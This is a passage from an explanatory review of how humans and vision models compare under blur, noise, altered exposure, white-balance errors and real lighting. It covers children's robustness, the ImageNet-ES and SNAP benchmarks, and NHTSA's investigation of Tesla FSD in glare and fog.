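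Training on similar pictures, which are easy to find online, probably explains part of the improvement on blur, noise and low contrast. It is less likely to explain why models are more accurate than people on the luminance checkerboard, which is rare outside a laboratory.

### How much visual experience children need

People might also be robust because they have seen so many images. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022) reasoned in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* that if robustness required a huge amount of experience, young children should be much less robust than adults. They tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults in 23,474 trials.

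The children saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then pointed to one of 16 icons on a printed sheet, with no time limit. One group saw pictures with salt-and-pepper noise, another saw eidolons, and a third saw pictures with conflicting shape and texture. To explain the noise, the experimenter told the children that somebody had spilled salt and pepper on the pictures.

Children aged four to six recognised fewer objects than adults, but noise reduced their accuracy by nearly the same proportion. Eidolon distortion affected them only slightly more than it affected adults. On the altered pictures, the children outperformed VGG-19 and ResNeXt, two networks trained on ordinary ImageNet. Robustness hardly increased after about age nine.

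Much of the difference in overall accuracy came from particular categories. On unaltered pictures, the youngest children were nearly as good as adults at recognising cars and aeroplanes, but recognised only 36% of clocks, while adults recognised 97%. This suggests that older children had learned more categories, rather than a new way of coping with altered pictures.

Huber and colleagues then estimated how many images a child has seen. A five-year-old has been awake for about 99.4 million seconds and moves their gaze to a new point about 2.56 times a second, which gives 254 million fixations. Counting each fixation as a new image probably overestimates the total, since consecutive fixations often show almost the same scene. The lower estimate in the table counts roughly one image every nine seconds for the five-year-old. For the models, the lower figure counts each training image once, and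 the higher one includes repeats.

| Observer | Lower count | Higher count |
|---|---|---|
| Child of 5 | 11 million | 254 million |
| Teenager of 14 | 32 million | 779 million |
| Adult of 28 | 84 million | 2.0 billion |
| VGG-19 | 1.3 million | 95 million |
| BiT-M | 14 million | 420 million |
| SWSL | 940 million | 978 million |
| SWAG | 3.6 billion | 7.2 billion |

Teenagers aged 13 to 15 and SWAG both scored about 65% on the moderately and strongly altered pictures. SWAG needed about nine times as many images as the teenagers, even if each of their eye fixations is counted as an image. BiT-M is a partial exception to this human advantage. It was about as robust as a child of six or seven, and it had fewer different training images than such a child would have seen at one image per second.

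Huber and colleagues used only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments, to avoid frustrating the children. This inflates the human lead over the models, but it should matter less for the comparison between age groups.

A fixation also differs from a training photograph. Children see continuous scenes, can touch and move objects, and are born with a visual system shaped by evolution. Huber and colleagues suggest that imagination and dreams might supply extra training examples. The estimates show that people become robust with less outside input than the largest models use, but not which of these advantages is responsible.

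The youngest children already relied mainly on shape, with a shape bias of 88%, compared with 97% for adults and at most 57% for the models. They also tended to fail on the same noisy pictures as adults. On these pictures, κ averaged 0.36 between people of different ages and 0.13 between people and models.

### Blurring the picture before the model sees it

Some of the difference in errors may arise because models receive fine detail that the human visual system filters out. Wolff and colleagues tested this by blurring only the models' pictures and reusing the human data from 2021.

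Imagen, a system built to generate pictures from text, had a κ of 0.31 with people when used as a classifier, a record at the time. Other researchers had suggested that learning to generate images made its vision more human-like. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen first shrinks each picture from 224 to 64 pixels across, which removes high spatial frequencies.

They applied the same shrinking to OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on two billion images from LAION, and then tried Gaussian blur instead. They did not retrain the model.

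| Observer | κ with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, original pictures | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, shrunk to 64 pixels | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred with σ = 2.5 pixels | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |

Shrinking the pictures alone took OpenCLIP past Imagen, so Imagen's result need not be explained by its ability to generate images. Blur worked slightly better and also raised κ for most of the other models tested. Stronger blur kept increasing shape bias, but κ peaked and then fell as the blur removed too much information.

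The physiological explanation is based on contrast sensitivity, which is 1 divided by the lowest contrast at which a person can detect a pattern of stripes. Someone who needs 1% contrast to detect broad stripes and 10% to detect fine ones has a sensitivity of 100 to the broad stripes and 10 to the fine ones. The contrast sensitivity function plots sensitivity at every spatial frequency, from broad stripes to fine ones. At 200 milliseconds, a Gaussian filter with a σ of about 2.5 pixels approximates this function best, and the same blur gave the highest κ. Filtering with the human function itself gave almost the same κ, 0.365.

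Wolff and colleagues also used a program to search for the filter that maximised κ. It found one that kept mainly low frequencies and reached 0.38. The program had learned from all the pictures used to score it, so this figure may be slightly too high.

Blur also brought OpenCLIP's accuracy down to exactly the human level, which makes a high κ easier to achieve. But similar accuracy doesn't guarantee a high κ, since the smaller CLIP model tested in 2021 was 70.8% accurate on the original pictures, close to people's 72%, and its κ was only 0.28. Removing fine detail therefore seems to have made OpenCLIP's errors more human-like as well as more frequent.

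If so, at least some of OpenCLIP's six-point lead over people came from detail that people could hardly use in a fifth of a second. The filter lowers the model's accuracy, so it does not make the model more robust. It may also suit only brief viewing. Wolff and colleagues did not test longer viewing times, when people become more sensitive to fine detail and can look at several parts of a picture.

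### Image-language models answering questions

Most image-language models are now used to answer questions, which takes more than choosing one of 16 labels. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 such models from four families with multiple-choice questions about pictures. They used 42 alterations at three strengths each and seven with only one strength, such as turning the picture upside down, making 133 conditions. They compared each model with its own results on unaltered pictures rather than with people, so the study doesn't measure the gap between humans and machines.

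With unaltered pictures, the nine models in the main comparison correctly answered between 85% and 91% of the questions in MMBench, which depend heavily on the picture. Strong darkening lowered accuracy by an average of only 1.6 percentage points. A mild version of glass blur, which imitates a view through textured glass, lowered it by 8.1 points. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from operations that resize or warp the picture.

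Some questions are answerable without looking. Saxena and colleagues therefore also removed the picture altogether and calculated

relative corruption error = (accuracy on unaltered pictures − accuracy on altered pictures) / (accuracy on unaltered pictures − accuracy without a picture).

One model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 42.0% without pictures and 90.2% with unaltered ones, a gain of 48.2 points. A loss of 1.6 points would be about 3% of that gain, and a loss of 8.1 points about 17%. Losing 100% of the gain would mean that an altered picture was no more useful than no picture.

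The correction matters most for questions that depend less on the picture. On MMMU-Pro, a harder set that requires more reasoning, the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B scored 31.5% with pictures and about 24% without. Because the pictures added only about 7.5 points, small changes in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The model's average score was slightly higher on altered pictures than on unaltered ones.

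Photographic negatives still caused problems, as they had for networks in 2017. Inverting the colours lowered the models' scores by 10.1 points on MMBench but only 1.4 on MMMU-Pro. Turning the picture upside down lowered MMBench scores more than 39 of the 42 graded alterations did at their strongest.

Saxena and colleagues conclude that these models handle changes in brightness better than changes to a picture's arrangement. The labels "mild" and "strong" need some caution, because nobody measured how hard people found the altered pictures. People, too, might lose more accuracy from glass blur than from darkening. As with the artificially darkened faces of 2016, a small loss here is weak evidence of how the models would do in a dark room.

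## 2024 to 2026: real objects photographed under controlled light

From 2024, researchers built test sets by photographing real objects under different lamp and camera settings. Corruption benchmarks and LAION-C start from finished photographs, and the searches for harmful lighting relied largely on rendered scenes. One of the new sets, SNAP, also includes human results for the same pictures.

### What an edit cannot reproduce

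A photographer can brighten a picture with any of three camera settings, and each has a side effect.

| Setting | How it brightens the picture | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shutter speed | The shutter stays open longer | Moving objects blur |
| Aperture | The lens opening is wider | Less of the scene is in focus |
| ISO (sensor gain) | The camera amplifies the sensor's signal | Noise becomes more visible |

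Changing the brightness of a finished file avoids these side effects but gets the noise wrong, as in the 2016 test with darkened faces. Photons arrive at random. If a patch of the sensor collects 10,000 photons on average, the number typically varies by about 100 (the square root), or 1%. With five stops less light (1/32 as much), the patch collects about 312 photons and the number varies by about 18, or 6%. Dividing the bright picture's pixel values by 32 makes it equally dark but leaves the variation at 1%.

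Brightening a dark photograph does not help either, because it multiplies the noise along with the signal. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* that the sensor's original electrical signal limits what any later processing can achieve. Moving a lamp is even harder to imitate, because the new shading and shadows depend on the object's shape.

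### White-balance errors

Cameras correct for the colour of the light in a step called white balance, then adjust colour and contrast further before saving the file. Afifi and Brown (2019), in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, studied how errors in white balance affect neural networks. After such an error, the later adjustments act on the wrong colours, so shifting the colours of a finished file does not have the same effect.

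Suppose a white-balance error halves a camera's blue signal, and the camera then raises contrast with the curve 3x² − 2x³. A bright blue value of 0.8 should come out as 0.90 but comes out as 0.35, 39% of the correct value. A darker blue value of 0.4 should come out as 0.35 but comes out as 0.10, or 30%. Multiplying the blue values in the finished file by a single number would not produce both errors.

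Afifi and Brown therefore learned the errors from examples. They had 1,797 correctly balanced photographs and ten other versions of each, made with five settings for the colour of the light and two camera styles. For a new photograph, their program finds the 25 examples with the most similar colours and applies a weighted average of their colour changes. On ImageNet's validation photographs, these emulated errors lowered the accuracy of six networks, from AlexNet to ResNet-101, by 10.2 to 11.2 percentage points.

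The researchers also rendered 518 raw sensor files with software that closely imitates a camera. Wrong white balance in these images lowered AlexNet's accuracy on ten categories from 79.2% to 73.4%. Emulated white balance errors had lowered its accuracy on the same categories by 13.6 points, so the emulation may overstate the damage, although the photographs also differed. Training on emulated errors raised AlexNet's accuracy on the wrongly balanced images to 78.8%.

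All these networks date from before 2018, and Afifi and Brown did not test people. But their explanation for the failures also applies to newer models. People tend to discard photographs with strong colour casts, so collections of web images contain few of them.

### ImageNet-ES

To study exposure, Baek and colleagues displayed 2,000 ImageNet photographs on a large screen in a dark room and photographed the screen, with two ceiling lamps on or off. Their dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 pictures. In the test half, the camera photographed each image at 27 manual settings, combining three values each of ISO (250 to 16,000), shutter speed (1/4 to 1/1000 of a second) and aperture (f/5 to f/16). The brightest and darkest combinations are about 17 stops apart. The camera also took five shots with automatic exposure.

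The table gives accuracy on 200 categories. "Best setting" is the single manual setting that worked best for the test pictures.

| Model | Original files | Automatic exposure | Average of 27 settings | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix and DeepAugment | 87.0% | 53.3% | 61.4% | 84.0% |
| OpenCLIP, large version | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
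| DINOv2, largest version | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

OpenCLIP and DINOv2 were trained on far larger collections than ResNet-50 and were much more robust. They still lost 10 to 16 points with automatic exposure, the setting most people use.

Surprisingly, ResNet-50 did worse with automatic exposure than with an average manual setting. Baek and colleagues attribute this to automatic exposure being designed for human viewers rather than networks. The screen may also have contributed, because a camera pointed at a bright screen in a dark room may brighten the whole scene and overexpose the screen.

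Baek and colleagues also tested whether training on edited pictures prepares a network for real changes in exposure. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 in several ways and tested it on ImageNet-ES and on matching pictures from ImageNet-C.

| Fine-tuning pictures | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with crops and flips | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| With simple colour edits, AugMix and DeepAugment | 57.4% | 49.1% |
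| Half replaced by photographs from ImageNet-ES | 51.8% | 55.8% |

Training on the edits added 6.4 points on ImageNet-C but none on ImageNet-ES, where training on real exposures added 6.2. This is good evidence that a corruption benchmark can miss the effects of a camera. However, each version learned from only about 1,000 original photographs, and the ResNet-50 in the earlier table gained a lot from a much larger programme of pretraining, AugMix and DeepAugment.

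ImageNet-ES provides less evidence about the effect of lamps. With automatic exposure, switching them on or off changed accuracy by only 2.4 to 4.4 points, but the camera was photographing a screen, which makes its own light and shows no new shadows when a lamp moves. Baek and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest using real objects or printed photographs.

### Choosing the exposure for the model

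The follow-up, *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025), used copies that reflect light, instead of emitting it, to reproduce 1,000 photographs. The team photographed these copies under six kinds of lighting, with the same 27 manual settings, and called the 192,000 pictures ImageNet-ES Diverse.

They also proposed Lens, a method for choosing camera settings. The camera photographs a scene at several settings, the model classifies every shot, and Lens keeps the shot with the highest probability for any one label. Lens does not need the correct label to do this. The table shows averages across 12 models, which scored 90.7% on the original files.

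| How the setting was chosen | ImageNet-ES | ImageNet-ES Diverse |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 65.6% | 21.4% |
| By the camera's automatic exposure | 59.8% | 34.2% |
| Best single setting for all pictures | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| By Lens | 85.6% | 59.8% |
| Best setting for each picture and model | 95.4% | 77.3% |

Automatic exposure beat random settings once the pictures no longer emitted light, which fits the idea that the bright screen had made the camera set the wrong exposure. The last row is too optimistic as a target because it counts a picture as correct if the model was right on any of the 27 shots, even by a lucky guess.

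Lens depends on the model being more confident when it is right. That held well enough on average here, but the networks in the 2018 comparison sometimes became more confident as pictures got worse. Lens also needs the scene to stay still while it takes all 27 shots, which took 2.41 seconds. A shorter version took 0.16 seconds, but for one small network it reduced accuracy on the Diverse pictures from 39.6% to 31.4%.

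Im, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement Plasticity*, compared real exposures with edited ones more directly. They tested seven methods that adapt CLIP to each photograph by comparing altered copies of it. Adding changes in brightness, hue and saturation to those copies lowered accuracy on ImageNet-ES for all seven methods, by 0.3 to 8.1 points, and changed it by less than a point on the Diverse set. Using Lens to choose among real shots raised plain CLIP's accuracy from 49.0% to 82.5% on ImageNet-ES and from 37.7% to 61.1% on the Diverse set. A vote across several real shots reached 87.9% and 67.3%, respectively.

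The edited copies all came from one automatic exposure, so they could not contain anything it missed. Editing might work better on a less damaged photograph.

None of these three studies measured human accuracy. Baek and colleagues say that people may struggle to make out some of the very dark or bright pictures selected by Lens, although a ResNet-50 classified Lens's selections fairly well. If so, people and models may need different exposures. Checking this would require testing both on the same photographs.

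### SNAP: the same photographs for people and models

In *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) ran such a test with real objects. They placed a table with a grey cloth between two LED panels in a blacked-out room. They arranged 100 scenes, each with two to five objects of one kind. The ten kinds were backpacks, ties, water bottles, cups, laptops, computer mice, remote controls, keyboards, phones and comic books.

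Kotseruba and Tsotsos used light of either 1,000 lux, roughly an overcast day, or 10 lux, roughly twilight. With a Canon camera on a tripod, they varied the shutter speed from 1/4000 of a second to 30 seconds, the ISO from 100 to 6,400 and the aperture from f/5.6 to f/22, all in one-stop steps. They kept 37,558 photographs after discarding those that were more than 95% pure black or white.

Different settings can give the same brightness, so they grouped the photographs by exposure value,

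EV = log₂(N² / t) − log₂(ISO / 100),

where N is the aperture number and t is the shutter time in seconds. For example, f/5.6 at 1/60 of a second and ISO 100 gives about 10.9, and so does f/16 at 1/30 of a second and ISO 400. The two pictures look equally bright, but the second has more of the scene in focus and more noise. For each level of light, the group closest to the camera's automatic choice counts as zero, and the other groups are numbered in stops above or below it.

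The study covered 52 models: 23 classifiers, 16 object detectors (which also mark where each object is) and 13 image-language models. The image-language models were asked what kind of object the picture showed and how many there were, with each question in both open-ended and multiple-choice form.

Forty-three people answered the same questions about 8,600 of the photographs in a dark room with a calibrated screen. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then a mask, and had unlimited time to answer. Nobody answered both forms of the same question, because the multiple-choice options would have given away the possible answers.

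### Who did better depended on the exposure

The table compares people with the image-language models.

| Photographs and questions | People | Image-language models |
|---|---|---|
| All exposures, all questions | 66% | 77%, 74%, 68% and 66% for the best four |
| Well exposed, all questions | 89% at best | 80%, 78% and 77% for the three strongest |
| Well exposed, multiple-choice naming | 98.3% at best | Four models did better |
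| More than three stops underexposed | Fell to chance | Did better than people |
| Overexposed | Stayed high | Nearly all did worse than people |

The overall averages depend on what share of the pictures are dark. Suppose people get 90% of ordinary pictures right and 20% of dark ones, while a model gets 80% and 60%. If half the pictures are dark, the model leads by 70% to 55%. If a tenth are dark, people lead by 83% to 78%. SNAP spreads its pictures evenly over the camera settings. Most photographers don't, so the 66% is a poor guide to how people would do on everyday photographs.

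Four models beat people at multiple-choice naming, so the human lead in the average score on well-exposed pictures must come largely from counting and open-ended answers. The scoring also counted answers as wrong if they ignored the requested format, so some models lost marks for giving long explanations when the question asked for one word or number. Kotseruba and Tsotsos conclude that most models fall short of people even under the best conditions, which is true of the combined score but not of the best models' ability to name the objects.

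The viewing conditions probably matter most for the dark pictures. These looked almost entirely black to people, but a program can still use differences of one or two steps in the pixel values. Someone with more time could let their eyes adjust or brighten the picture, and might then recognise much more. People in the room could probably have named the objects easily even at 10 lux. The result applies to dark photographs seen for a fifth of a second, and doesn't show that models recognise objects better than people in dim rooms.

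Longer viewing would probably help people with ordinary pictures too, especially with counting. Like Geirhos and colleagues, Kotseruba and Tsotsos chose a short viewing time because most of the models pass information forwards only. The human lead on overexposed pictures is more convincing because people achieved it with only a glimpse.

The image-language models were open-source, had at most about eight billion parameters, and included Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-VL. Kotseruba and Tsotsos picked open models so they could relate the results to the training data. Saxena and colleagues have since tested the newer Qwen3-VL family, though on edited pictures. The nine-point gap on well-exposed photographs may well have closed for the strongest models of 2026, but finding out would require testing them on SNAP.

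Classifiers also had trouble with very dark and very bright pictures, especially dark ones. One large model trained on two billion web images still got over 70% right when pictures were almost entirely black or almost entirely white. Object detectors did worse on overexposed pictures than on dark ones, mostly because they failed to recognise objects rather than locating them wrongly.

Only two of the 23 classifiers scored about as well on SNAP as on ImageNet. The others scored 10 to 50 points lower, but not all of the drop was due to exposure. Most of ImageNet's photographs date from before 2009, and many networks labelled modern phones as iPods. Within two stops of the best exposure, eight of the ten best classifiers matched or beat their ImageNet scores.

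### Different answers for nearly identical pictures

SNAP includes many sets of photographs that show the same scene at the same brightness but with different camera settings. The photographs in each set look almost the same to a person. Even the five best classifiers were inconsistent on nearly 10% of these sets, and some other models were inconsistent on over 20%.

Kotseruba and Tsotsos counted a set as inconsistent if the standard deviation of its scores was larger than their mean. If each photograph scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this test is lenient, and the figure of nearly 10% would leave out sets where a classifier was mostly right but sometimes wrong. For example, a set with seven right answers out of ten has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.46, so it would not count as inconsistent. A set with only three right would count, because its standard deviation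 is also 0.46 but its mean is 0.3.

Pictures that look alike can also differ in noise and depth of focus, and in brightness if they were taken at different light levels. Reducing the light from 1,000 to 10 lux removes about 6.6 stops, but the zero points for the two levels are only six stops apart. These small differences may explain some of the changed answers, though they hardly justify misidentifying an object such as a cup.

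This part of the study has no human comparison. Each person saw a scene only twice, at exposures at least four stops apart, so the results do not show how often people would change their answers.

### The settings behind the training pictures

Kotseruba and Tsotsos also looked for the cause in the training data. They examined the camera settings stored in many of the image files from 13 collections, including ImageNet and LAION-400M. Cameras were in automatic modes for 72% of the photographs and manual modes for 26%. The settings clustered around a few values, such as ISO 100, 200 and 400 and shutter speeds of 1/30, 1/60 and 1/125 of a second. Most pictures were also taken in well-lit places, and they call this overall skew capture bias.

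The figures come from only the 3.3% of images in the collections (44.7 million of 1.3 billion) that had all three settings on record. Websites often strip this information, and the files that keep it may not be typical.

Capture bias could explain why the models did best on well-exposed photographs, but so could the loss of information in very dark or very bright ones, since people also did best on well-exposed pictures. The fine-tuning experiment with ImageNet-ES is better evidence that training data matter, because it changed only the training pictures. In SNAP, the classifiers least affected by extreme exposure had been trained on the largest collections, and LAION contains a wider range of exposures than most. Those models were also larger, so the range of exposures may not be the only reason.

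SNAP is limited to one camera, ten kinds of object and a plain background. Because its two lamps never move, it measures the effect of the amount of light but cannot show whether people or models cope better when the light comes from a new direction.

### Glare and fog on the road

Poor visibility matters most when a mistake can be fatal, as in driving. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes using only cameras, while a human driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. It includes a system meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

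In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating how Tesla's FSD responds to sun glare, fog and airborne dust. According to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, the investigation followed four crashes, including one in which a Tesla Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian.

NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage, on 18 March 2026, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). This step means the agency has found enough to suggest a real and significant safety problem, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. It can lead to a recall. The case now covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility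 Conditions*. NHTSA (2026) counts one death and one injury.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Jalopnik reports that Tesla later updated the warning system, but that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

The investigation was still open on 2 July 2026, when NHTSA asked Tesla for more information in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Tesla had until 12 August to reply, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the website Electrek. NHTSA also asked about a 2024 change that turned the visibility warning from red to yellow and removed its sound.

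Nine crashes cannot show whether FSD copes with glare better or worse than people do. That comparison requires crashes per mile for FSD and for unaided drivers in similar conditions. The count is also uncertain because Tesla's records may omit some of the worst crashes. Senator Markey's office pointed out in a 2026 letter that Tesla may receive no data when a crash destroys the car's communication system. Because a person supervises FSD, each crash involves either a failure by both the driver and the system or a warning that came too late for the driver to respond.

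The investigation can still establish whether the warning system works, because that does not depend on how well people see in glare. A driver who relies on FSD needs to know when its cameras are failing, even if a person would have trouble seeing the same road.
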